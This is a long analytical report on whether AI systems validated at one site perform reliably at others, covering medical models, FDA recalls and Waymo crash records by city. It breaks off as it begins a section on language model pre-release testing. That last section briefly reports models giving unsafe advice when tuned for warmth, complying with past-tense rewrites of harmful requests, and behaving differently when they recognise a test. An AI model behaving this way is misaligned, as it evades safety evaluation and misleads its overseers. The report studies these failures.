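Sensitivity can also change with the mix of severe and mild cases. If the model catches 95% of severe cases and 50% of mild ones, its sensitivity is 80% where two thirds of cases are severe and 65% where one third are. A hospital that knew the model's sensitivity for severe and mild cases, and its own mix of the two, could use the transport formula to predict this fall, but published validations often give only the overall sensitivity.

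### A pneumonia model that could recognise the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained neural networks on chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital or both. They tested each model on new images from those hospitals and on images from a hospital network in Indiana. The table gives the AUC for each test.

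| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The model's AUC was 0.931 on the pooled data but only 0.733 and 0.805 on the two hospitals separately. The pooled score was higher because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of NIH's. AUC measures how often a model ranks a patient with the disease above a patient without it. In about 73% of these pairs in the pooled data, the patient with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and the patient without it came from NIH. A model can rank all of those pairs correctly by recognising the hospital, without using any signs of disease in the lungs.

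Zech and colleagues found that a rule ranking patients only by their hospital reached an AUC of 0.861. They also trained a network to identify the hospital from an X-ray, and it was correct more than 99.9% of the time for NIH and Mount Sinai. The small labels that mark left and right on an X-ray could help it identify the hospital.

Zech and colleagues tested whether the pneumonia models used signs of which hospital an image came from by building training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. When one hospital had far more pneumonia than the other, the models did better on pooled images from those hospitals but no better in Indiana. This is good evidence that a model will use signs of the hospital if doing so improves its results, although the researchers could not rule out other differences between the hospitals.

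The two models trained at a single hospital showed no significant drop in AUC in Indiana, but Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, too few to rule out a fall of 0.1 for either model. Both models were also badly calibrated at each other's hospitals. The calibration slope, which should be 1, was 0.047 for the Mount Sinai model at NIH and 10.4 for the NIH model at Mount Sinai.

Zech and colleagues reproduced CheXNet, a research system, for a simulated screening task, so hospitals had no product to withdraw. Their result is still a good reason to distrust any single accuracy figure based on pooled data from several hospitals.

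### Epic's sepsis model at Michigan and afterwards

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of medical records software, sold a model that scored every inpatient's risk of sepsis. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic built the model using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Hundreds of hospitals then used it.

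Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays, or 18%. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis and flagged the other 843, who accounted for about 12% of the alerts. Only 183 of those 843 had not received antibiotics in good time, so the model raised about 38 alerts for each patient whom an alert might have helped. Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A different alert threshold would have changed the number of alerts and missed cases, but not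 the AUC.

Much of the drop from about 0.8 to 0.63 probably came from a change in the definition of sepsis rather than from moving the model to Michigan. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to that of the federal health agencies and left out scores the model gave after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that its definition was not the clinically meaningful one.

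A later Michigan study supports this reading. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* reports that the model identified high-risk patients correctly 87% of the time over the whole hospital stay. The figure fell to 62% for predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% for those made before anyone ordered a blood culture. Jenna Wiens, who co-wrote the study, suspected that the model was partly picking up doctors' suspicions from the records. If so, its accuracy at a new hospital would depend on how early the doctors there act, and it would appear most accurate where doctors already act early and so need it least.

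Hospitals also differ in ways that a definition can't explain. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests of the first version. Researchers who studied nine hospitals in one network suggested that such models may be most useful where patients are less severely ill, according to Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

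Epic released a second version in 2022. By August 2025, organisations with 731 hospitals used it, while more than 100 organisations still used the first. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the second version in 227,091 encounters at four health systems. To compare the systems, they set the alert threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases it could score. The last row of the table is calculated from their figures.

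| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory, Georgia | MetroHealth, Ohio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold score | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of alarms that were true | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out because no early blood count was available | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| Share of all sepsis cases caught | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

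The second version did better than the first at every site, with AUCs similar to or above the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported, which suggests that it transferred much better. But hospitals could not safely have copied each other's thresholds. With Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of the cases scored, and with Michigan's threshold of 14, Emory would have had more false alarms.

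The blood counts matter because the model is unreliable without one in a patient's first hour. Wong, Currey and colleagues left out patients who already met the criteria for sepsis by then. Hospitals differ in how quickly they can run the test, so one with a slow laboratory would get less from the same software, and the AUC would not show this.

All four systems had also tuned the model on their own past patients before using it, so the study provides no evidence about an untuned copy. In effect, Epic now distributes a method for fitting the model along with the model. Each hospital gets a slightly different version, so validating the model at one hospital strictly tests only that hospital's version. The study also did not measure whether fewer patients died.

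### Eye screening in Thailand and India

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can cause blindness if untreated. Google developed a model that detects it in photographs of the back of the eye, which a nurse or technician can take where there is no eye specialist.

In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics that used the system, to learn which conditions there affected the model's performance and the nurses' work. Before the system arrived, nurses had assessed each photograph themselves and then sent it to an ophthalmologist for review. Beede and colleagues found that some nurses were better at assessing the photographs than others. The standard of care that the software replaced therefore differed between clinics, so the software's benefit could vary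 even if its accuracy did not.

Photograph quality was an obvious problem. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* reports that the system rejected between 8% and 39% of images in Thailand, and that poor lighting and weak internet connections disrupted screening. A test on clear photographs would have missed these problems. If unreadable photographs require a visit to a distant specialist, a poorly lit clinic can send many healthy people there even if the model makes no wrong diagnoses.

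A larger Thai study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues, 2022), followed 7,651 patients and found that the system was 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening disease. Regional specialists checked every image as a precaution. Of the patients, 31.5% received a referral, for reasons including disease, unreadable images and poor eyesight. The study ended in March 2020, before Beede and colleagues published their findings, so it can't show whether Google had fixed the problems they described.

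The best evidence of performance in ordinary use comes from southern India, where the system has screened more than 600,000 people. For *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) sampled photographs of 4,537 patients from 45 sites and had American ophthalmologists grade the photographs. The table compares their result with those of earlier tests they list.

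| Test of Google's system | Condition | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| American images, 2016 | Disease needing referral | 90.3% | 98.1% |
| French images, 2016 | Disease needing referral | 87.0% | 98.5% |
| Thai images, 2019 | Moderate or worse disease | 96.9% | 95.6% |
| Thai clinics, 2022 | Sight-threatening disease | 91.4% | 95.4% |
| Indian sites, 2019–2023 | Sight-threatening disease | 95.9% | 94.9% |

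The tests differ in conditions and patients, so small gaps between the rows mean little, but performance did not collapse in any of them. The developers had trained the system partly on images from Indian hospitals, so India was not an entirely new setting.

For the most severe disease, the sensitivity in India was 97.0%, the specificity 96.4% and the prevalence 3.7%. From these figures, the formula gives about 51% for the share of alarms that were true, and the actual share was 50.7%. Brant and colleagues also report that every patient with severe disease received a referral, because the system graded the few severe cases it understated as moderate, and a moderate grade was enough for a referral.

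The results may somewhat overstate the system's accuracy. Several of the researchers worked for Google, and the study included only images on which all three graders reached a consensus, which probably removed some of the hardest. The system also rejected 21% of the photographs as unreadable, while the graders rejected 13%. The sample contained 146 severe cases, or about three per site. The study is strong evidence about average performance across the 45 sites, but one site could have had a faulty camera for months without much effect on the overall results.

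Google now licenses the system to partners in India and Thailand. Google (2025) announced that one of them, Perceptra, plans about a million screenings in Thailand over ten years.

Other eye-screening systems have had less consistent results. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Image Assessment Software* compares two products. One of them, IDx-DR, had a specificity of 68.5%, compared with 90.7% in the trial that preceded its American approval, so it gave false alarms for 31.5% of healthy patients instead of 9.3%. Its sensitivity was higher than in the trial, at 95.9% instead of 87.2%, so it flagged a larger share of patients with the disease as well as those without it. A clinic that planned its specialist appointments from the trial results would have had too few.

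*Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* found sensitivities from 59.7% to 97.7% and specificities from 14% to 96% among several products used in Indian public clinics. A buyer could therefore learn little about a competing product from the good record of Google's system.

### Recalls of authorised devices

Recalls are a cruder measure of what happens after approval, but they cover many more products. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found that makers had recalled 60 of 950 AI devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in a total of 182 recalls. Of these recalls, 109 were for diagnostic or measurement errors, and 43% came within a year of clearance. Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a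 recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for factors such as medical specialty and type of company.

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found a weaker link in a slightly smaller set of 903 devices (*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*).

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
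| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| No information | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

In these raw figures, devices without a study were recalled three times as often. After adjusting for more than 30 other factors, Ren and colleagues found that devices with no information had 1.39 times the recall rate of those with a study. The 95% range, 0.84 to 3.52, includes 1, which would mean no difference. They still describe the risk as increased because they counted an 80% probability of an increase as enough.

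The adjustment may have gone too far, though, because it included safety problems that users and makers had reported. If poor validation leads to such problems and they lead to a recall, adjusting for them removes part of the effect the researchers wanted to measure. Some adjustment is still necessary, because devices that combine software with hardware had a recall rate of 12.1%, compared with 2.1% for software alone, and hardware can fail for reasons unrelated to where the model was trained.

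Neither study measured how much hospitals used each device. Even a bad device will rarely be recalled if no hospital uses it. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in Lee and colleagues' study but 99% of the recalled units, which may only mean that they sell more.

Ren and colleagues found that problems with how people used a device were among those most closely associated with recalls. Makers had recalled 12 of the 31 devices with such a problem on record. Ren and colleagues suggest that these problems can arise when a hospital uses a device in conditions unlike the original ones. That is plausible, but the category also covers ordinary misuse, so we cannot tell from the recalls how often a move to a new site was the cause.

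A clinical study does not guarantee that a device will work in another hospital. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) found in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* that, of the 13 recalled devices that had a clinical study, only four had published details of the study's design.

### One external validation or a test at every site

Researchers disagree about how far a hospital may rely on tests done elsewhere. Some think a model that has done well at several outside hospitals should be fit for use at others, much as a drug is after good trials. Others think every hospital should test a model on its own patients and keep testing it. Wong, Currey and colleagues cite a 2023 article titled "There is no such thing as a validated prediction model" and recommend local validation of the sepsis model.

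The sepsis results support local testing, because the right threshold ranged from 14 to 37 across four large health systems that had all tuned the model. Software updates, new cameras and changes in the patient population are further reasons to test repeatedly, since Brant and colleagues name all three as possible causes of a decline.

A small hospital would struggle to measure the software's sensitivity on its own patients. To estimate a sensitivity of about 80% to within 10 percentage points, a hospital needs about 61 patients with the condition. Michigan had 1,345 sepsis cases in four months and would reach 61 in less than a week. A hospital with ten encounters a day and MetroHealth's sepsis rate of 2.2% would need about nine months. To detect a later fall in sensitivity from 80% to 70%, the smaller hospital would need about 290 cases from before the fall and 290 from after it. Each set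 would take about three and a half years to collect, and Epic would probably have changed the software by then.

Someone also has to establish which patients had the condition. Brant and colleagues used three ophthalmologists for each photograph, a process they call costly. Their sample yielded only about eight severe cases a quarter across all 45 sites, too few to rule out a high miss rate even if the system detected every one.

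Testing a model already in use has another difficulty, which money can't solve. Doctors define sepsis partly by the tests and treatment they order, including blood cultures and antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both, the patient becomes more likely to count as a sepsis case, and the alert more likely to count as correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their results, although sepsis rates at the four systems stayed close to earlier levels. The usual remedy is a silent trial, in which the model runs but nobody sees its scores. A hospital can do this before it switches the alerts on, but it would have to switch them off to repeat the trial.

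The case for local testing is strong, but requiring every hospital to prove a model's accuracy would exclude small hospitals or produce tests with too few cases to detect an inaccurate model. It would be more practical for a small hospital to count alerts per day or rejected photographs, which takes only weeks and requires no diagnoses. If the system rejects 30 of the first 100 photographs, the clinic needs a better lamp or camera, whatever the model's sensitivity. Groups of similar hospitals could better measure sensitivity by pooling their cases, as long as they report results by site where the numbers allow. The pooled results would not reveal a fault peculiar to one hospital, and that hospital's simple counts would reveal only some of those faults.

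### American and European rules

Most AI devices in the United States reach the market through the FDA's 510(k) route. The maker must show that a device is substantially equivalent to an existing one, but does not need to test its clinical effectiveness on new patients. According to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, weak evidence can carry over from one device to the next, because each is accepted for its similarity to the last. A separate route for novel devices, De Novo, requires makers to demonstrate safety and effectiveness independently. Neither route requires a new test at each hospital that buys the device.

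After clearance, device makers must report adverse events to the FDA, and health professionals may do so. This reporting works better for an overheating battery than for a model that misses more sepsis cases in one hospital than in another. Each missed case looks like an ordinary hard diagnosis, and only counting the missed cases would reveal the pattern.

In Europe, makers have to issue safety notices when they correct a device already in use. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, adds duties for high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that need an outside body's assessment. When preparing the training and test data, the maker must take account of the geographical, behavioural and functional setting where the system is meant to work, as far as its purpose requires. The maker must also collect performance data after sale, and the hospital must monitor the system according to the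 maker's instructions. These duties did not yet apply in October 2026. When they do, a maker will have to consider the kinds of hospital it sells to, but it will not have to validate the model at each hospital.

Lee and colleagues suggest that the FDA could instead grant clearances that lapse unless the maker supplies confirmatory data. That would give makers a reason to keep counting errors after a sale. They would probably count them at large hospitals, where cases accumulate fastest, so the FDA would also have to specify which kinds of site the data must cover.

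## Automated driving systems moved to new cities

Driverless taxi companies also use one software design at many sites. Unlike most makers of medical software, they usually operate the product themselves and know how far every vehicle has driven. Most of the public evidence comes from Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, notes in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that Waymo publishes its driverless mileage and other companies do not. Waymo opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, so its record can also show what happened when the design moved to new cities.

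### Before a city opens

An operational design domain is the set of roads, places, weather and speeds in which an automated driving system is meant to work. Within it, Waymo's cars do all the driving and nobody has to be ready to take over. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that the domain is part of any safety claim, and that extending the claim beyond it takes more evidence.

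According to Waymo, the cities in its crash comparison get no appreciable snowfall, so neither its own record nor its human benchmark provides evidence about driving in snow. In July 2026, Waymo was preparing to start driverless operation in Denver, where snow is common. It could exclude snow from the cars' operating domain and park them when it snows.

Waymo enters a city in stages. It first maps the streets and drives them with a specialist behind the wheel. It then runs cars with nobody in the driver's seat and only employees as passengers. This was the next step for Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa. In Dallas and Houston, Waymo carried about 250,000 riders from interest lists between February and August 2026 before it opened booking to everyone. It adds freeways separately, after driverless testing on them.

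Waymo bases its decision to go driverless on a readiness review. For each new version of the system, it compares test results with acceptance criteria for the vehicle, its driving and its operation. It then makes a safety case, which is an argument that the remaining risk is not unreasonable. Some of the evidence comes from simulation. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, near Phoenix, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. These results cover only the kinds of crash that human drivers had in Chandler.

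Waymo has published its acceptance criteria, and outsiders can see when a city moves from one stage to the next. Waymo's public crash data do not include each city's results against the criteria, so outsiders cannot use the data to reproduce the decision. Outsiders can check much more after the opening, because companies must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and Waymo links its own figures to those reports.

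### Waymo's crash record by city

Waymo's latest comparison with human drivers covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Its own researchers do the analysis, with methods they have published in peer-reviewed journals. For the human benchmark, they use police-reported crashes and traffic volumes from the counties where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. They weight each small area by its share of Waymo's miles, much as the transport formula weights groups. They also raise the human injury rate because about 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police.

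The table covers crashes in which anyone was hurt, regardless of who was at fault. The 95% ranges and the counts of serious crashes are calculated from Waymo's rates. The ranges don't account for uncertainty in the human benchmark.

| City | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction (95% range) | Serious-injury crashes, Waymo / expected for humans |
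|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% (62–78%) | 1 / 9 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% (87–93%) | 2 / 32 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% (55–74%) | 0 / 10 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% (71–92%) | 0 / 4 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% (74–95%) | 0 / 2 |

The reductions differ between cities by more than chance would explain, but most of the difference comes from the human rates. The human benchmark for San Francisco is 3.4 times the one for Phoenix. Waymo's rate ranges only from 0.52 to 0.86. If its true rate were the same in all five cities, chance would produce differences this large nearly one time in five.

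Waymo's crash rate in Phoenix predicted its rate in San Francisco better than the percentage reduction in crashes did. Multiplying the crash rate of San Francisco's human drivers by the Phoenix factor of 0.29 would have predicted about 1.9 injury crashes per million miles, almost three times Waymo's actual rate of 0.67. Its Phoenix rate of 0.56 was much closer. Road engineers usually apply the ratio to new sites because they expect local conditions to affect crashes about equally with and without a safety measure. That assumption may not suit driverless cars because they replace local drivers, whose habits are one of those conditions.

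The evidence about serious injuries is much weaker in Atlanta, the newest city, which Waymo (2026) first included in June 2026, using data up to March. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes the company's estimate that a typical driver would have had about 1.2 serious-injury crashes over those miles, while Waymo had none. An average driver would also have had none about 30% of the time. By June, the expected number had risen to about 1.9. Waymo lists the reduction as 100%, but by the 3/n rule, having no crashes is still compatible with a rate about 1.6 times the human one. The evidence is much stronger in Los Angeles, where Waymo had no serious-injury crashes and ten were expected.

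### An independent count

In *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from IIHS, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the companies' descriptions of 977 incidents from July 2021 to December 2024 and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They did this instead of adjusting the human figures for unreported crashes. They left out about a quarter of the incidents, mostly because the incident was off the public road, was not really a crash or happened while a human was driving. Of the remaining 736, they judged 159 to be reportable or possibly reportable, and 64 of those involved a driverless Waymo.

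Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's rate was 68% below the human rate, with a 95% range of 60% to 75%. This is good independent evidence of a large overall reduction, although Waymo supplied the mileage data. But the results by city look quite different from Waymo's own. The IIHS injury column is calculated from the rates in the preprint.

| City | All reportable crashes, IIHS | Injury crashes, IIHS | Injury crashes, Waymo |
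|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | −76% | −81% | −71% |
| San Francisco | −35% | −76% | −90% |
| Los Angeles | −71% | −77% | −65% |
| Austin | +3% | No Waymo injury crashes | −84% |

The Austin result is based on two crashes in about 555,000 miles, a mileage figure reported by Collision Repair Mag. The true crash rate there could have been anywhere from 87% lower than the human rate to nearly four times as high. San Francisco had 25 crashes, and its 95% range runs from 4% to 58% below the human rate.

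San Francisco has the smallest of the clear reductions for all crashes in the IIHS study but the largest reduction in Waymo's analysis. Much of this difference comes from which human drivers each study used for comparison. In Phoenix, IIHS found 1.33 human injury crashes per million miles, or 1.96 after adjustment for the 32% that go unreported, and Waymo's benchmark is 1.95. The two figures are also close in Los Angeles, at 2.54 and 2.49, but in San Francisco the adjusted IIHS figure is 1.87 and Waymo's is 6.71.

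The likely reason is that IIHS averaged over the whole urban area, while Waymo gives most weight to the dense streets where its cars do most of their driving. Nearly half of Waymo's reportable crashes in the IIHS study were on roads with a limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes, so the two groups probably drove on different kinds of street. Waymo's benchmark seems fairer in this respect, but it makes the result for San Francisco depend heavily on the weighting. The traffic data are also annual averages, so Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day.

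The mix of crash types also matters. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than its benchmark, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Software has less control over rear-end crashes, and the Waymo was the car in front in 13 of the 15 two-vehicle ones that IIHS counted. The total reduction should therefore be smaller in a city with many rear-end crashes, even if the software performs just as well there. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types across all companies that file federal reports. This comparison needs no mileage data, but it cannot show whether any company's vehicles crash less often than human drivers do.

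Neither analysis can show whether Waymo's rate of fatal crashes is lower than that of human drivers. The IIHS data imply that human drivers are involved in one fatal crash per 45 million miles on these roads. By the 3/n rule, Waymo would have to drive about 136 million miles in a single city without a fatal crash to show that its rate there was lower, and even in Phoenix it has driven only 92 million.

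### The choice of human driver

Some critics think the average human driver is the wrong standard. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) calls "safer than humans" an "unlivable standard". Teoh and colleagues also say that a crash rate below the human rate does not by itself make a deployment safe, because the human rate includes crashes by drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers.

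Waymo replies that the comparison measures its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive drivers cover. It also cites a study of insurance claims, carried out with the reinsurer Swiss Re, in which Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than all drivers and 90% fewer than drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021, a harder benchmark. This is a good answer to the question of whether a city has fewer crashes with Waymo than without it, but it does not show that Waymo drives as well as a careful person would.

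Another objection is that driverless cars often have no occupants who could be injured. IIHS found that 31 of the 64 Waymos in reportable crashes were empty. Waymo points out that its cars' airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with an airbag deployment in any vehicle were also 82% below the benchmark. Empty cars therefore cannot explain most of the improvement, though they probably explain some of it.

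Without the correction for unreported crashes, the overall reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. The effect is larger in Los Angeles, where the reduction would be 49% instead of 65%. Waymo acknowledges that reporting may vary between places, so a national correction could be too large or too small for a particular city.

Lin and colleagues raise the question of independence, because Waymo has both the mileage that makes a comparison possible and an interest in the outcome. They do not consider its analysis invalid for that reason, but they ask for open methods and independent replication where possible. Waymo's downloads meet much of this request, since they include the mileage in each small area and the federal report number of each crash, although outsiders still have to trust the mileage figures.

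### A forecast for a city with no record

Insurers have to set a price for a new city before it has any crashes to count. In *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, Jang (2026) tried to forecast crash rates from 648 crashes that Waymo reported in four cities between June 2025 and April 2026. The simplest version of the method works like empirical Bayes, giving a city's own rate more weight the more Waymo has driven there. Phoenix's rate of 2.90 crashes per million miles got a weight of 0.455, and combining it with the average of 5.59 gives an estimate of 4.37. Because a new city has no rate yet, Jang added a score for how similar two cities are in their roads, population, land use and human crashes, so that the estimate for Boston could give more weight to San Francisco's data than to Phoenix's.

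To test this, Jang hid one city at a time and predicted its crashes from the other three. Models that allowed crash rates to differ between cities predicted far better than a model with a single rate, but adding the similarity scores did not improve the predictions further. The scores may still be useful, but four cities are too few to tell, and Jang estimates that it would take about twelve.

The forecasts for new cities were very wide. For Miami, the 95% range ran from 0.045 to 11.3 crashes per million miles, a factor of 250. Jang's medians for Miami, Boston and Denver also look too low. They are between 0.7 and 1.2, while the lowest rate in any of the four existing cities was 2.9. In the model, the software version used for most of the driving multiplies the crash rate by an estimated factor of about six, and the forecasts appear to leave this out.

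Jang also had to estimate each city's mileage, and put Austin's at 7.3 million miles for the whole period. Waymo's totals imply that its cars drove about 5 million miles there in the first three months of 2026, so Jang's crash rate for Austin, the highest of the four, is probably too high. Denver has the narrowest forecast of the three new cities because its streets resemble those of Austin and Phoenix. Its winter is the least familiar of the three, but the forecast doesn't reflect this because the model's weather data cover rain and fog, not snow.

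### Stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights, because children may be crossing. In September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a bus stopped with its lights flashing and its stop arm out. NHTSA opened an investigation the next month. In November, the Austin school district told Waymo that its cars had illegally passed school buses 19 times since the start of the school year, including at least five times after a software change that was supposed to prevent it. Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 vehicles that December. The district recorded more illegal passes afterwards, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) began its own investigation in January 2026.

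Waymo had driven more than 100 million driverless miles by then, but its crash record could not have revealed the fault, because a car that passes a bus without hitting anyone produces no crash report. Even if the fault had injured one child every 50 million miles, it would have added only 0.02 to Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. As on the English motorways, one hazard can increase while the total falls. The useful measure is the share of stopped school buses that Waymo's cars pass illegally, but total mileage does not show how many they met.

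The fault may not have been specific to Austin. Other states have similar laws, and Austin's buses carried cameras that filmed passing vehicles. The same fault could have gone uncounted in a city without such cameras, so monitoring at a new site can reveal a fault that already existed.

The cameras also made the software change easy to test. There had been 19 passings in about 14 weeks, or about 1.4 a week. At that rate, there was only a 2% chance of three weeks of term without a passing, so the district could learn within a month whether a fix had worked, and it learned that the first one had not. The district had also asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads while buses were collecting and dropping off children, which would have narrowed the operational design domain until the fix was proven, but Waymo declined.

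Other failures also had little to do with average crash rates. Hawkins, a transport journalist, reports that some safety advocates consider Waymo's data incomplete. A robotaxi that blocks an ambulance, as one did in Austin in March 2026, may cause serious harm without a collision. Waymo's competitor Cruise stopped driverless operation in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Cruise's engineers might have tested thousands of ordinary encounters with pedestrians without learning how the car would behave with someone underneath it.

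Local traffic rules also cause problems for driver-assistance systems, although a human remains responsible for the driving. Before Tesla released its city-driving software in China in February 2025, Elon Musk told investors that Chinese bus lanes, many of which are closed to cars only at certain hours, were one of the main difficulties. After the release, some drivers reported fines for driving in bus lanes. A system could break this rule every day without any effect on its crash rate.

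Waymo's average injury rate has carried over well between five American cities. This does not show that its cars will handle every local rule or rare event in a new city, so the company needs to test for those separately.

### What regulators ask for

American federal rules require companies to report crashes but not the miles they drive. Since June 2025, the rules have also exempted more crashes that cause only minor damage. Researchers currently cannot calculate a crash rate for Waymo's competitors, so Teoh and colleagues want companies to report monthly mileage by location, with driverless and supervised miles listed separately. Neither the current rules nor this proposal covers a vehicle that passes a stopped school bus without crashing, so such a violation would become known only if somebody complained.

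California has more control over where driverless cars operate. A company needs approval from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles to operate them in a new area, and a permit from the Public Utilities Commission to charge passengers. Lin and colleagues report that the state has also adopted rules that require more safety reporting than its old system, which focused on disengagements (occasions when a test vehicle left automated mode).

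Waymo's planned moves to London, Munich and Singapore will be a harder test than its move from Phoenix to Austin. In London, traffic keeps to the left, and the signs, junctions and driving habits are different. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 aims for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", a higher standard than the average driver in Waymo's benchmark. The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027. The Act provides for monitoring after approval, but Waymo has had difficulty finding mileage figures for attentive drivers, which suggests that crash rates alone will not show whether a company meets the standard.

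Under United Nations Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, a country that applies the regulation has to accept an approval from another that does. The system must still obey the traffic rules of whichever country it is driving in, so a manufacturer that brings an approved system to a new country has to learn the local rules and show that its cars follow them.

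## Language models: pre-release tests compared with behaviour in use

The developer of a general-purpose language model releases it to millions of people at once and finds out only later what they do with it, whereas a carmaker knows which country it is entering. People use these models for anything from writing code to asking about a rash. The trained model is the same for everyone, but its users and setup differ from site to site. Users may write in another language or be in more trouble than the people who tested the model. A business may add its own standing instructions, connect the model to tools such as a browser or a payment system, and let staff act on its answers without checking them.

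### The evaluation gap

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between how models perform in tests before release and how they behave in the real world, and gives three reasons for it.

Many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) do not measure what they are meant to. In a multiple-choice test, for example, a model can often find the right answer by a shortcut. Even a sound score may not predict behaviour in use. In one experiment, researchers tuned models to sound warm, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, though their benchmark scores hardly changed. A company could therefore make its chatbot less safe by making it friendlier, without the usual tests showing it. Testers also cannot foresee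 every way in which a model might fail. Some models, for example, refuse a harmful request but comply when the user rewrites it in the past tense.

Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test, a difficulty that roads and crash barriers do not present.

These examples show that the gap exists, but not how large it is. To measure it, someone has to forecast, before a model is released, how often it will misbehave, and then compare that forecast with how often it misbehaves in use.

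### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI did this for the company's own products in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, after removing identifying details. The method has four steps.

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model. Cut each one off after a message from the user.
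2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Have another model grade each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven are harmful content, such as hate or help with violence, and most of the rest are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing facts. The share of replies with each kind is the forecast.
4. After release, apply the same graders to the new model's real conversations and compare.

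The table shows nine of the 20 results for GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026. Rates are per 100,000 replies.

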